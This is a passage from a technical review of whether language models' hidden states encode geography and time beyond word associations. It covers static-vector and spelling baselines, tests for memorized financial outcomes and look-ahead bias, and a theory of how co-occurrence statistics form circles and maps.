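The real data are similar. Differences between countries make up 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude, so predicting from a place's true country alone outscores every language model tested. Within countries, GloVe's predictions had almost no correlation with the true positions (0.06 for latitude and 0.05 for longitude). Pythia reached 0.20 and 0.12, and Llama-2-7B reached 0.35 and 0.23. On the places that have entity vectors, the vectors reached 0.25 and 0.11, compared with 0.36 and 0.24 for Llama-2.

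Barenholtz then replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, which removes any differences between places in the same country. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Part of the gain comes from correcting places that the probe had put in the wrong country, but the probe's local detail contributed little to the score.

Word associations are well suited to identifying which country a place is in, since places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from static word vectors. This removed a third or less of the variation among the hidden states, but it lowered the probe's R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions had almost no effect. The information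 the probe uses therefore overlaps heavily with the information in word vectors.

Another of these tests, in which Barenholtz removed everything predictable from a place's country, is less informative than it looks. R² fell to 0.01 or less, but it would have fallen almost as far if the hidden states had contained perfect coordinates, because only the 3–4% of variance within countries was left to predict.

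A new probe fitted to what remained after this removal reached within-country correlations of 0.55 and 0.53, well above the original 0.35 and 0.23. An ordinary probe mostly fits differences between countries, so it misses local detail that the hidden states contain. When Barenholtz also removed what GloVe vectors could still predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of Llama-2's local geography is therefore missing from averaged word vectors, although richer associations might supply it. This local geography is also rough, since a correlation of 0.55 explains only about 30% of the variance within countries.

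### Why the century test shows less

For historical figures, a predictor given only the century of death has an R² of 1.00. No method orders people well within a century, and the best correlation there was 0.14, for the entity vectors. Barenholtz concludes that methods with a higher R² here are better at finding the right century.

That is true, but it would also be true of a perfect timeline. The death years have a standard deviation of roughly 450 years, while years spread evenly over a single century have one of about 29. About (29/450)², or 0.4%, of the variance is therefore within centuries, however a model represents time. A century, unlike a country, is also an arbitrary slice of a continuous scale, and nothing about how people write changes suddenly in 1700. Moreover, a probe that is typically off by 84 years could not be expected to order people within a century. The result shows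 that Llama-2's timeline is coarse, not that the model stores centuries as categories.

### Leaving out whole continents

If a model has a real map, that map should help a probe place a continent the probe wasn't fitted to. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, fitted the probe to the other four, and calculated R² over all the held-out predictions. Barenholtz tested the timeline the same way, using five periods of history.

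| Input to the probe | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

Every score for places is negative, so predicting the average coordinates of all places would have been more accurate. The probe still did better than chance in Gurnee and Tegmark's country holdout, which was an easier test. Leaving out a continent also removes most of the neighboring countries that help a probe place a missing country.

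The failure on longitude is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear probe could fail in this way even on a perfect globe. Suppose that each hidden state is simply a place's position on a sphere, and that the probe trains on three points on the equator, at 0°, 90° east and 180°. Let *x* be the position along the axis that runs through 0° and 180°, so that *x* is 1 at 0°, 0 at 90° east and −1 at 180°. The exact fit is

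$$\text{longitude} = 90 - 90x$$

A place at 90° west also has *x* = 0, so the probe puts it at 90° east, on the opposite side of the world. When Barenholtz left out the Americas, Llama-2's median longitude error was 152 degrees. A globe-like representation could produce an error that large.

This explanation does not apply to latitude, which closely follows height along the globe's axis. Llama-2's median error in latitude was 34 degrees when the probe's training data left out Europe and 54 degrees when it left out Oceania. The probe evidently did not rely on a single north–south scale that works everywhere. The hidden states might still contain one, since a probe with thousands of weights can instead use regional clues that happen to work on the continents in its training data.

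The results for dates favor the language models. Entity vectors and Llama-2 predicted year of death about equally well when the people in the test set came from the same periods as those in the training set. When whole periods were left out of training, the entity vectors did worse than guessing the mean, while Llama-2 still scored slightly above zero. Its score is low partly because the probe has to extrapolate to the earliest and latest periods. In the three middle periods, Llama-2's median errors were 97 to 133 years, compared with 156 to 183 for GloVe. Word associations that date people well in periods covered by training apparently transfer less well to other periods than what Llama-2 encodes.

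### A baseline from spelling alone

Some of the information in these datasets is available without any word associations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates and dates in all six of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets from counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. Garg then asked how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the published Llama-2 probes covered:

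$$\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}$$

| Dataset | R² from spelling | Remainder covered, Llama-2-7B | Remainder covered, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Artworks | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

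For New York, Garg could not detect any information from the language model beyond what spelling provides, probably because many of the names contain a borough or a number. This removes the basis for Gurnee and Tegmark's hint that larger models may be forming maps of single cities. For the world and the US, the probes explain most of what spelling does not.

Spelling also complicates the case for word associations. Its R² of 0.61 for world places is slightly higher than the scores for averaged word vectors, though the results are not strictly comparable because Garg chose the best of several linear and nonlinear predictors and Barenholtz used only a linear one. Still, many of the names include a state or province, which averaged word vectors can pick up as easily as letter counts can. Some of the word vectors' success may come from these labels rather than from subtle patterns in how people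 write about a place.

The entity vectors are a more demanding baseline than spelling. When their scores replace the spelling scores in Garg's formula, Llama-2-7B accounts for about half of what the vectors leave unexplained for coordinates, but at most a tenth for year of death.

### What the static vectors do not match

The entity vectors' clearest weakness is precision. Half of Llama-2's predictions were within 758 kilometers of the true location, compared with 2,448 kilometers for the entity vectors. The entity vectors match Pythia when measured by R², but Pythia's median error was less than half of theirs. R² is based on squared errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent can outweigh many accurate ones. Pythia apparently places most names fairly well and a minority very badly, while the entity vectors are less precise overall.

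The comparison also favors the entity vectors in two ways. First, a language model has to work out which entity "Springfield" or "John Smith" refers to, whereas each entity vector is already matched to the right one. Second, Wikipedia is the main source of the place names, and Wikipedia2Vec learns partly from the links between Wikipedia articles. An article about a town usually links to its region and its neighbors, so these vectors may record location more directly than ordinary prose does. Barenholtz accepts that the comparison is unfair and treats the vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once the entity has been identified.

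A harder problem is that the word-association explanation has no obvious limit, since a defender can attribute almost any advantage of a language model to richer associations. To make the explanation testable, its supporters would have to name in advance something that associations cannot do. Barenholtz suggests that a map should make it possible to put places within a country in the right order and to work out where a country lies relative to distant ones. Llama-2 has some of the first ability, and more of it than an ordinary probe reveals.

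Static vectors also cannot show whether a model uses the information. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activity of one neuron in Llama-2-7B, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. No baseline for probe scores can explain this result. But the experiment shows only that the model uses something related to dates, which could be a summary of word associations rather than a timeline.

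Barenholtz found a similar pattern in claims about inner states. Averaged word vectors separated sentences about pain from matched controls, though less well than language models did. They also identified the correct emotion, out of twelve, in 41–51% of stories written to avoid naming it.

Barenholtz concludes that a high probe score, even on entities the probe has not seen, does not show that a model represents the world rather than just word associations. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world, and says the comparisons cannot fully distinguish richer associations from something different in kind. Barenholtz recommends that researchers always report results from static vectors for the same entities and look for cases where the two explanations make different predictions, such as places whose described location differs from what their names and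 neighbors suggest.

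## The case that the models recall known outcomes

Barenholtz's baselines can show that a language model captures more than simple word associations, but not whether the extra information comes from inference or memory. Llama-2's training text runs to September 2022, so when the model processes a 2012 headline about a company, its hidden states can contain information about what happened to the company over the next ten years.

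Traces of known outcomes can look like latent structure. Suppose the training text covers two decades of a retailer's growth, and the hidden state for any headline about the retailer records, roughly, "this company did well". A researcher fits a regression from hidden states to stock returns for 2004 to 2009 and tests it on 2012. The regression gives weight to the trace because companies that did well overall also tended to do well in 2004–2009. It correctly predicts a good 2012 for the retailer because the trace reflects that year too. The researcher may conclude that the model detected a lasting strength that investors had overlooked, but the trace came from text written after the company had succeeded.

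### What models remember about economies and companies

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that a language model's economic forecasts cannot be trusted for periods that its training text covers. They found that models recall exact values of economic and financial data from before their training cutoff. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report in *MemGuard-Alpha* that, in this study, GPT-4o gave closing levels of the S&P 500 stock index to within 1% for dates in its training period but did much worse on later dates. Neither instructing a model to respect a historical boundary nor masking identifying details prevented this recall.

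They argue mainly on logical grounds that accuracy alone can never separate skill from memory once a model has read the outcome, because either could produce an accurate forecast. They add that any evidence of memorization gives only a lower bound on how much the model has memorized, because it may encode more than a given question brings out. Buckmann and colleagues' results support this, since their probes often found more about a county than the model's answers contained. The argument about accuracy does not rule out tests that compare several models, dates or companies, because memory and skill can produce different patterns across them.

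Recall varies widely with the year and the size of the company. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked models about 197,000 questions on the annual revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies between 1980 and 2022. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. Llama 3 70B answered correctly for 54% of companies when asked about 2017, but only 6% when asked about 1995. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.7 times as high for a company with ten times the market value.

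It also had about 1.2 times the odds of a wrong figure, because the model was more likely to give a number at all. A confident answer about a large company therefore doesn't prove that the model remembers the figure. All the models Shah and colleagues tested on the full dataset also did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018–2020, which suggests that recall can weaken well before a model's official cutoff.

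### When recall counts as knowledge

If a model learned Lisbon's latitude from an encyclopedia and a probe recovers it, the hidden state still encodes where Lisbon is. Recall undermines only the stronger claim that the model worked out the latitude from scattered clues. The same applies to a county's unemployment rate, even if the model recalls it only partly.

Recall invalidates a forecasting test, which is supposed to measure what someone could have known at the time. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan formalize this requirement in *Large Language Models* (2024). A prediction test is valid only if nothing leaks from the training text into the evaluation sample. They think economists can manage the problem by choosing models and designing studies carefully. Tshitoyan and colleagues took similar care when they predicted new thermoelectrics using only earlier abstracts.

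Many properties of companies fall between these cases. A company's industry rarely changes, so a model that recalls it from later text is still right about earlier years. Its share price relative to its book value depends on what investors thought that year, and later text may reflect whether they were right.

### Splitting a headline's vector into parts

*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (Chun He, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to find memory of known outcomes in a model's vectors. It uses Dow Jones headlines about single US companies and tests return forecasts from 2004 to 2025. Chun He ran each headline through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 and through RoBERTa, an older and smaller model whose training text ends in July 2019. For each model, Chun He averaged the last layer's hidden states over the headline's tokens to get one vector per headline. A ridge regression,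 refitted for each test year on data from earlier years, then used the vectors to predict the stock's return from the next market opening to the one after.

The forecasts' daily rank correlation with actual returns averaged 0.024 for RoBERTa and 0.027 for Llama-2. Trading on forecasts with correlations this small can still be profitable across many stocks. But a much simpler method did better, at 0.033. It sorted headlines into 873 event categories, such as an analyst's downgrade, and predicted the average return that had followed each category in the past.

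To find out what the forecasts relied on, Chun He split each vector in two ways:

$$E - \bar{E} = C + F + I \qquad \text{and} \qquad E - \bar{E} = E_L + E_D$$

Here $E$ is the headline's vector and $\bar{E}$ is the average over all headlines. $C$ is the effect of the event category. $F$ is firm identity, estimated from up to six earlier years, which is how a firm's headlines usually differ from other firms' headlines about the same kinds of event. $I$ is the remainder. The other split separates the historical level $E_L$, the firm's average over the preceding 12 months, from the current deviation $E_D$.

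Suppose each headline's vector is a single number, and the average across headlines is 0. Headlines about downgrades average −3, headlines about one firm average 2 higher than other headlines of the same kind, and a headline about a downgrade of that firm has a value of −0.5. Then *C* is −3, *F* is 2 and *I* is 0.5. If the firm's headlines averaged 1 over the preceding year, the historical level is 1 and the deviation is −1.5.

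The forecast is linear, so it is the sum of separate contributions from each part of the vector, which makes memory easier to locate. A memory of how a firm fared over many years would be much the same for every headline about that firm, so it should appear in firm identity and the historical level but not in the deviation.

Chun He also reproduced a monthly trading strategy from Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026). It averages each firm's vectors over a month, removes the part that 132 standard firm characteristics explain, and uses the rest to decide which shares to buy and which to sell short. Its score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns fluctuate. The table compares RoBERTa and Llama-2 with ChronoGPT, a model whose training text ends in December 1999, before the first headline in the data.

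| 2004–2025 | ChronoGPT | RoBERTa | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of the daily forecast | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| Share of the daily forecast's success from event category | 82% | 80% | 66% |
| Share from firm identity | 4% | 6% | 16% |
| Share from the remainder | 14% | 14% | 19% |
| R² for price-to-book ratio, from firm identity alone | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Sharpe ratio of the monthly strategy, first month | 1.38 | 1.79 | 3.62 |
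| Share of that return from the historical level | 44% | 51% | 76% |
| Sharpe ratio using only news more than three years old | 0.21 | 0.43 | 1.96 |

"Success" here means the covariance between the forecast and the next day's returns. Llama-2's advantage over RoBERTa is concentrated in firm identity and the historical level, which is where we would expect it if Llama-2 were recalling known outcomes.

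The last row is the most suspicious. With Llama-2, news more than three years old still predicted returns. The Sharpe ratio was about 0.8 even for returns 36 months after the trading signal, when the news was more than six years old. Investors are unlikely to take that long to react to a headline. Either Llama-2 picks up lasting traits that affect a firm's returns, or it has memorized what happened.

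### What changes at the training cutoff

Lasting traits should keep predicting returns after the training cutoff, but memorized outcomes should not. Chun He therefore compared the rank correlation between each part of the daily forecast and returns before and after January 2023, the first month of the first full year after Llama-2's cutoff.

| Part of the forecast | Model | 2004–2022 | 2023–2025 |
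|---|---|---|---|
| Historical level | RoBERTa | 0.0068 | 0.0085 |
| Historical level | Llama-2 | 0.0134 | 0.0061 |
| Current deviation | RoBERTa | 0.0229 | 0.0187 |
| Current deviation | Llama-2 | 0.0209 | 0.0210 |

Llama-2's historical level lost more than half of its predictive power. A fall like this could simply reflect a change in the stock market, so Chun He measured it relative to RoBERTa:

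$$\text{relative ratio} = \frac{r^{\text{Llama-2}}_{\text{after}} \,/\, r^{\text{Llama-2}}_{\text{before}}}{r^{\text{RoBERTa}}_{\text{after}} \,/\, r^{\text{RoBERTa}}_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *r* is the average rank correlation. If a change in the market affects both models in the same proportion, it cancels out and the ratio is 1. For the historical level, the ratio was 0.36, with a 90% interval of 0.21 to 0.68. For the deviation, it was 1.23, so Llama-2 did not get worse on both measures.

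The drop was also larger for firms about which a model would have had more to recall. The ratio was 0.16 for the firms with the most news and 0.47 for those with the least, and 0.10 for large firms compared with 0.26 for very small ones, although the intervals overlap. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that models recall more about large companies.

The timing fits recall less well, because Llama-2's advantage in the historical level had largely disappeared by 2021, more than a year before its official cutoff. Chun He suggests that the effective cutoff may be earlier, since other researchers have found that web text collected just before a cutoff consists largely of older pages. Shah and colleagues found weaker recall of 2021 and 2022, which supports this explanation, although they tested different models.

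### Estimating how much is memory

Chun He then built a model of the vectors to estimate how much of the prediction came from memory. In this model, a headline's vector is

$$E_t = a_K + q\nu + g z_t + \eta\,\tilde{\theta}_i + \zeta_t$$

The terms stand for the event category, the details of the story, the firm's lasting state, the memory of firm *i*, and noise. The memory $\tilde{\theta}_i$ is a standardized total of the unexpected news about the firm's business over the 30 years before the model's cutoff.

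A faint memory of which companies generally did well could account for much of the 0.013 correlation for Llama-2's whole historical level. With 21 trading days a month, the total covers 7,560 days, so its correlation with the news on any one of them is $1/\sqrt{7560}$, or about 0.011. Llama-2's correlation is also small because stock returns are so hard to predict.

Let ω be the share of a model's predictive covariance that doesn't come from memory. After both cutoffs there are no outcomes left to remember, so ω is 1. If everything except memory changed in the same proportion for both models, the relative ratio is approximately

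$$\frac{\omega_{\text{Llama-2}}}{\omega_{\text{RoBERTa}}}$$

If RoBERTa had no memory, a ratio of 0.36 would mean that 64% of the historical level's earlier success in Llama-2 came from memory. Chun He fitted the full model to 49 statistics from the data and estimated this share at 62% for the historical level and 70% for firm identity. The corresponding estimates for RoBERTa were 8% and 11%.

These figures depend on the assumption that only memory changed differently in the two models. The deviation should contain no memory, yet its ratio was 1.23 instead of 1, so the assumption isn't exactly right. If firm identity and the historical level improved in the same way, Chun He's estimates of memory are too low. As a check, Chun He also compared the models across the Januaries from 2008 to 2016, before either model's cutoff. The ratio for the historical level was never as low in those years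 as in 2023.

The model also misses some features of the data. It attributes 95% of Llama-2's first-month trading return to the historical level, compared with 76% in reality, and it doesn't explain why the advantage faded in 2021. The evidence that memory inflated Llama-2's forecasts is fairly strong, but the exact share is uncertain.

### What survives without later text

The headlines are still useful when the model's training data includes nothing published after them. With ChronoGPT, event categories still account for most of the daily forecast's success. The historical level still contributes to the monthly strategy, but this fades after about six months. The three-year-old news that was so useful with Llama-2 has no detectable value with ChronoGPT.

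However, ChronoGPT is a poor substitute for Llama-2. The version Chun He used has about 1.6 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on only 7 billion tokens of distinct text. Given "IBM is a company that makes", it continues with "money", whereas RoBERTa names computers. A model this weak might fail to recognize lasting traits of firms even if the news described them, so its failure doesn't prove that Llama-2's success came from memory.

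Llama-2's own results after its cutoff are more informative. From 2023 to 2025, trading on three-year-old news earned a Sharpe ratio of 0.04, compared with 1.96 over the whole period. But firm identity, estimated only from headlines published after the cutoff, still explained 24% of the variance in price-to-book ratios among held-out firms, compared with 29% over the whole period. RoBERTa's figure fell from 17% to 15%, so Llama-2 kept most of its advantage in describing firms but lost its advantage in using their history to predict returns.

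This is evidence that the vectors encode real differences between companies. It doesn't rule out recall, because a company that was expensive relative to its book value in 2021 was probably still expensive in 2023, and Llama-2's training data could have included the earlier valuation. Repeating the test on companies that went public after the cutoff would reduce this problem.

### Why some researchers think the bias is small

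Didisheim and colleagues, who designed the monthly strategy, argue that look-ahead bias is probably minor in regressions on a model's vectors. According to Chun He, they reason that developers train the model to predict tokens rather than returns. They also found that versions of ChronoGPT trained with and without later text performed almost identically. They attribute their larger model's advantage to its size.

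The argument about objectives is weak. Developers do not train language models to encode latitudes either, yet probes recover them. A regression can use any stored information that correlates with its target, regardless of why the network stored it.

The comparison of ChronoGPT versions is better evidence, but Chun He points out that a small model may retain too little for later text to make a difference, and that total performance can stay high while its sources change. Llama-2's monthly strategy still had a Sharpe ratio of 2.57 in 2023–2025, the best of the three models, even though the historical level's share of the return had fallen from 76% to 18%. A researcher who looked only at the Sharpe ratio might see no sign of memory. The other models' shares also fell, so the market probably caused part of this shift.

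Songrun He, Lv and colleagues (2025), who developed ChronoGPT, reached a similar conclusion to Didisheim and colleagues. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, they predicted next-day returns from news headlines between 2008 and 2023. Their ChronoBERT strategy, which used only models trained on text from before each prediction, had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80. The much larger Llama 3.1, whose training text covers the whole period, reached 4.90, and the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that the bias from training on later text is modest in this application. Chun He's results suggest that this is because next-day forecasts rely mostly on the type of event, which is in the headline, so recalling the outcome would add little.

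Levy (2026) found a serious problem with a different task, predicting changes in earnings from models' representations of financial statements. Chun He reports that Levy's predictions worked mainly when the models' training text extended beyond the date of the statements. The two results are compatible if the size of the bias depends on the model and the task, as Songrun He and colleagues stress.

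Models should be less able to recall known outcomes when the task gives them few cues. In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, Izadyar (2026) gave GPT-4o 174,820 releases of economic data, such as inflation or trade figures, and asked whether each should strengthen or weaken the currency. The prompts named the currency and the statistic but gave no date. A trading strategy based on the answers had a Sharpe ratio above 0.7.

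Izadyar tested for recall in several ways. The model correctly identified the year of a release only 5.6% of the time on average. Izadyar also compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose training text ends two years earlier, and found no significant change in their relative performance over those two years. The strategy's returns were also unrelated to those of a portfolio built from the model's answers when asked to recall currency returns. Two years is a short period for detecting a change in a currency strategy, but the three results together make recall an unlikely explanation.

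### Later outcomes and earlier training text

The cleanest way to rule out memorized outcomes is to test models on events that happened after their training ended. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this in real time by asking models to estimate economic indicators before their official release.

The main weakness of testing on outcomes after a model's training cutoff is the shortage of data. Chun He had only 35 months after Llama-2's cutoff for the monthly strategy, and the wait for data starts over with each new model. Such tests also don't rule out all help from recall. A model whose training ended in 2023 cannot recall a company's 2025 profits, but it can recall the 2022 profits, which are often a good guide. A successful forecast is still valid, but it may not have required the model to infer anything beyond what it had read.

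Chronologically trained models allow tests on much longer periods. Songrun He and colleagues trained their first ChronoBERT model only on text from before 2000, going through the same 7 billion tokens more than 70 times, and then updated it year by year to 2024. To check for leaks of later text, they asked each version to name the president inaugurated after various elections. No version correctly named a future president who had not yet served. This test would catch a large leak, but not a few stray pages about a particular company.

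The small supply of dated text limits what such models learn, so a poor result is as ambiguous as the one in Gawronsky and Huang's test with ChronoBERT. Larger models should help. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) have trained one with four billion parameters on a trillion tokens of dated text, though it is still far smaller than the leading models.

### Hiding names and detecting training text

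Researchers also remove company names from the text to keep the model from recalling what happened to the company. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* showed that commercial models can often identify the company in an anonymized article, so removing names does not reliably prevent recall.

Anonymizing text can also remove legitimate information. Chun He rewrote headlines about earnings and measured how much the forecasts changed. Removing or swapping the company's name moved Llama-2's forecast by about 0.75 standard deviations. Reversing the direction of the news moved it by 2.03 standard deviations, while multiplying or dividing the reported figure by ten moved it by only 0.15. Part of the name's effect may come from facts that investors also knew, such as what the company sells. Roy and colleagues report that other researchers found anonymizing text can do more damage than the look-ahead bias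 it is meant to remove.

Researchers use membership inference to try to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. If this worked, they could discard forecasts that involve material from the training data.

Roy and colleagues tested five such methods on seven models with different cutoffs, using prompts about 50 large US companies. For a given date, they asked whether the scores could identify which models had that date in their training period. They measured this by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. With the raw scores, the AUC reached 0.99. But some models give higher scores than others to every text. When they adjusted for this, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, or roughly chance.

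They also found that combining the score with the distance from the cutoff date produced a perfect AUC of 1. That result is circular because the cutoff date also defines whether a prompt counts as part of the training period. An earlier version of the paper reported that filtering out suspicious forecasts greatly improved a trading strategy, but the improvement disappeared after they corrected errors in their calculations of costs and returns.

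Whether a model knows an entity at all is easier to detect. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish real names from invented ones that were rare or absent in the training text. The probes' AUC was above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. However, recognizing a company's name is different from remembering its return on a particular day, and only remembering the return would spoil a forecast.

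### Asking about the outcome without the news

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test that asks for the outcome directly. They gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure, lookahead propensity (LAP), is the probability that the model gives to a definite answer:

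$$\text{LAP} = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$$

In July 2020, Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose roughly 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, stock symbol and the date, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. For dates in 2024, after the model's cutoff, LAP was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 cases.

A model may remember an outcome without using the memory in its forecasts. To test whether it does, Gao and colleagues fit the regression

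$$Y = \beta_1 \hat{\mu} + \beta_2\,\text{LAP} + \beta_3\,(\text{LAP} \times \hat{\mu}) + \epsilon$$

where *Y* is the actual return and $\hat{\mu}$ is the model's forecast from a headline: 1 for good news, 0 for neutral news and −1 for bad news. The coefficient $\beta_3$ measures whether forecasts are more accurate when the model appears to remember the outcome. If it is positive, Gao and colleagues conclude that memory has contaminated the forecasts.

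Consider four invented cases:

| Company | LAP | Forecast | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| B | 0 | −1 | −0.1% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.4% |
| D | 1 | −1 | −0.4% |

The regression fits these exactly with $\beta_1 = 0.1$, $\beta_2 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = 0.3$. A regression on the forecast alone would give a coefficient of 0.25, so good news would seem to predict a return of 0.25%. If memory alone explains the difference between the two pairs, the true figure for someone who cannot see the future is 0.1%.

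The real data were 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. When the model's forecast was one step more favorable, the next day's return was 0.21 percentage points higher on average. This effect grew by 0.067 points, or about a third, when LAP was one standard deviation higher. Gao and colleagues found a similar but smaller pattern when the model predicted companies' capital spending from transcripts of their calls with investors. In both tasks, $\beta_3$ was no longer significant after the cutoff.

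$\beta_3$ could also be positive without any leak. The model is most likely to remember days with heavy news coverage, and headlines on those days may be a better guide to the next day's return. The results after the cutoff don't settle this, because LAP was almost zero for every company. With so little variation, the regression cannot reliably measure an interaction, even if important news still had a larger effect. Comparing companies with similar amounts of coverage but different LAP would be more convincing.

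LAP also isn't a pure measure of memory. If confident answers were usually correct, returns should differ greatly between days when the model confidently reports a rise and days when it confidently reports a fall. Gao and colleagues estimate a difference of only about half a percentage point, so many confident answers must be wrong. LAP can also miss memory, since a model that answers "unknown" may still have a trace of the outcome in its hidden states. The test could be adapted to look for such traces by using a probe's prediction as $\hat{\mu}$ and replacing LAP with a second probe fitted to hidden states from the name and date alone.

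## How facts no sentence states leave traces in word statistics

Text can carry facts that it never states, because the world influences which words people use together. Barenholtz showed that static vectors learned from these patterns support much of the published decoding of maps and timelines. Karkada and colleagues explain mathematically why counts of word pairs can contain this information. They prove that if how often two words appear together depends only on how far apart the things they name are in time or space, the resulting vectors form circles, curves or maps.

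### From pair counts to vectors

The theory starts from a table with one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary. The entry for words *i* and *j* is

$$M_{ij} = 2 \times \frac{R_{ij} - 1}{R_{ij} + 1}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is how often the two words appear near each other, divided by how often they would by chance. The entry is usually close to the pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of $R_{ij}$. When $R_{ij}$ is 2, for example, the entry is 0.67 instead of 0.69. But the entry always lies between −2 and 2. For two words that never appear together, the mutual information is minus infinity, while the entry is a manageable −2.

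Each entry describes one pair of words, but the table's eigenvectors describe patterns across the whole vocabulary. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps the same proportions when the table is multiplied by it. The factor that scales the list is called the eigenvalue. Patterns with larger eigenvalues account for more of the table.

In earlier work, Karkada and other colleagues showed that word2vec approximately learns the strongest of these patterns. Word *i*'s coordinate for pattern *μ* is

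$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$$

where $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is the word's number in the eigenvector and $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue. A vector of 300 numbers therefore keeps about 300 patterns and drops the rest.

### Four seasons on a circle

In an invented table for the four seasons, the entry is 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.4 for neighboring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones.

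| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 1.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Scaling each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the seasons' vectors:

| | Same for all (1.9) | Winter–summer (0.9) | Spring–autumn (0.9) | Alternating (0.3) |
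|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Spring | 0.69 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Summer | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Autumn | 0.69 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

The first column does not distinguish the seasons. The two middle columns place the seasons in calendar order, and because their eigenvalues are equal, the seasons lie on a circle with a radius of 0.67. The last column raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle that researchers call a Pringle, after the potato chip. Vectors that keep only the three strongest patterns lose the bend but still contain the circle.

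No single entry in the table shows that the seasons form a cycle. However, unlike a calendar, the circle has no direction. The count is the same for winter and spring as for spring and winter, so the vectors cannot show which comes first. A probe's labels would have to supply the direction, just as they supply north and south on a map made from word counts.

### Months, years and places

The same reasoning works for any number of equally spaced words on a ring. Let $C(d)$ be the table entry for two words a distance *d* apart, and give the word at position $x_j$ the value $\cos(kx_j)$, a wave around the ring. Multiplying the table by this wave gives, for the word at $x_i$,

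$$\sum_j C(x_j - x_i)\cos(kx_j) = \Big[\sum_d C(d)\cos(kd)\Big]\cos(kx_i)$$

Because *C* is the same in both directions, the sine terms cancel, and the result is the same wave scaled by the number in brackets. Every wave that fits a whole number of times around the ring is therefore an eigenvector. The exact form of *C* determines only which waves are strongest.

On Wikipedia, the association between two months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them, so the slowest waves are the strongest. The sine and cosine waves with one cycle per year have equal eigenvalues and together form a circle. Waves with two cycles per year add the saddle. The assumption that only distance matters holds fairly well for months. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane found that, in a smaller sample of Wikipedia, the interval between two months accounted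 for 87% of the variation in the table's entries.

A range of historical years has a beginning and an end, so the waves do not have to fit into it a whole number of times. The slow waves give an open curve, and the faster ones add ripples. The curve that Karkada and colleagues obtained from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that their word statistics no longer depend only on distance in time.

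For places, the patterns are slow waves across a map. Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns expected for the 48 contiguous US states if association depended only on distance. They found similar patterns in static vectors, in an embedding model and in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. This evidence is less rigorous than the evidence for months, because they judged the match from maps and chose the formula's settings by eye. They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which reflected whether a state's name had two tokens, as "New York" does.

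A linear probe can recover approximate coordinates from waves by adding them together to form a nearly straight line. If position increases steadily around a ring and then jumps back to its starting value, the slowest sine wave alone accounts for 61% of the variance in position, the two slowest for 76% and the five slowest for 89%. On an open line, which has no jump, one wave can account for almost 99%. Karkada and colleagues prove that the error keeps shrinking as the probe receives more components, though more slowly for a map than for a line. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a few principal components were enough to rank places and dates fairly well, while a high R² required many more.

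### Deleting the direct evidence

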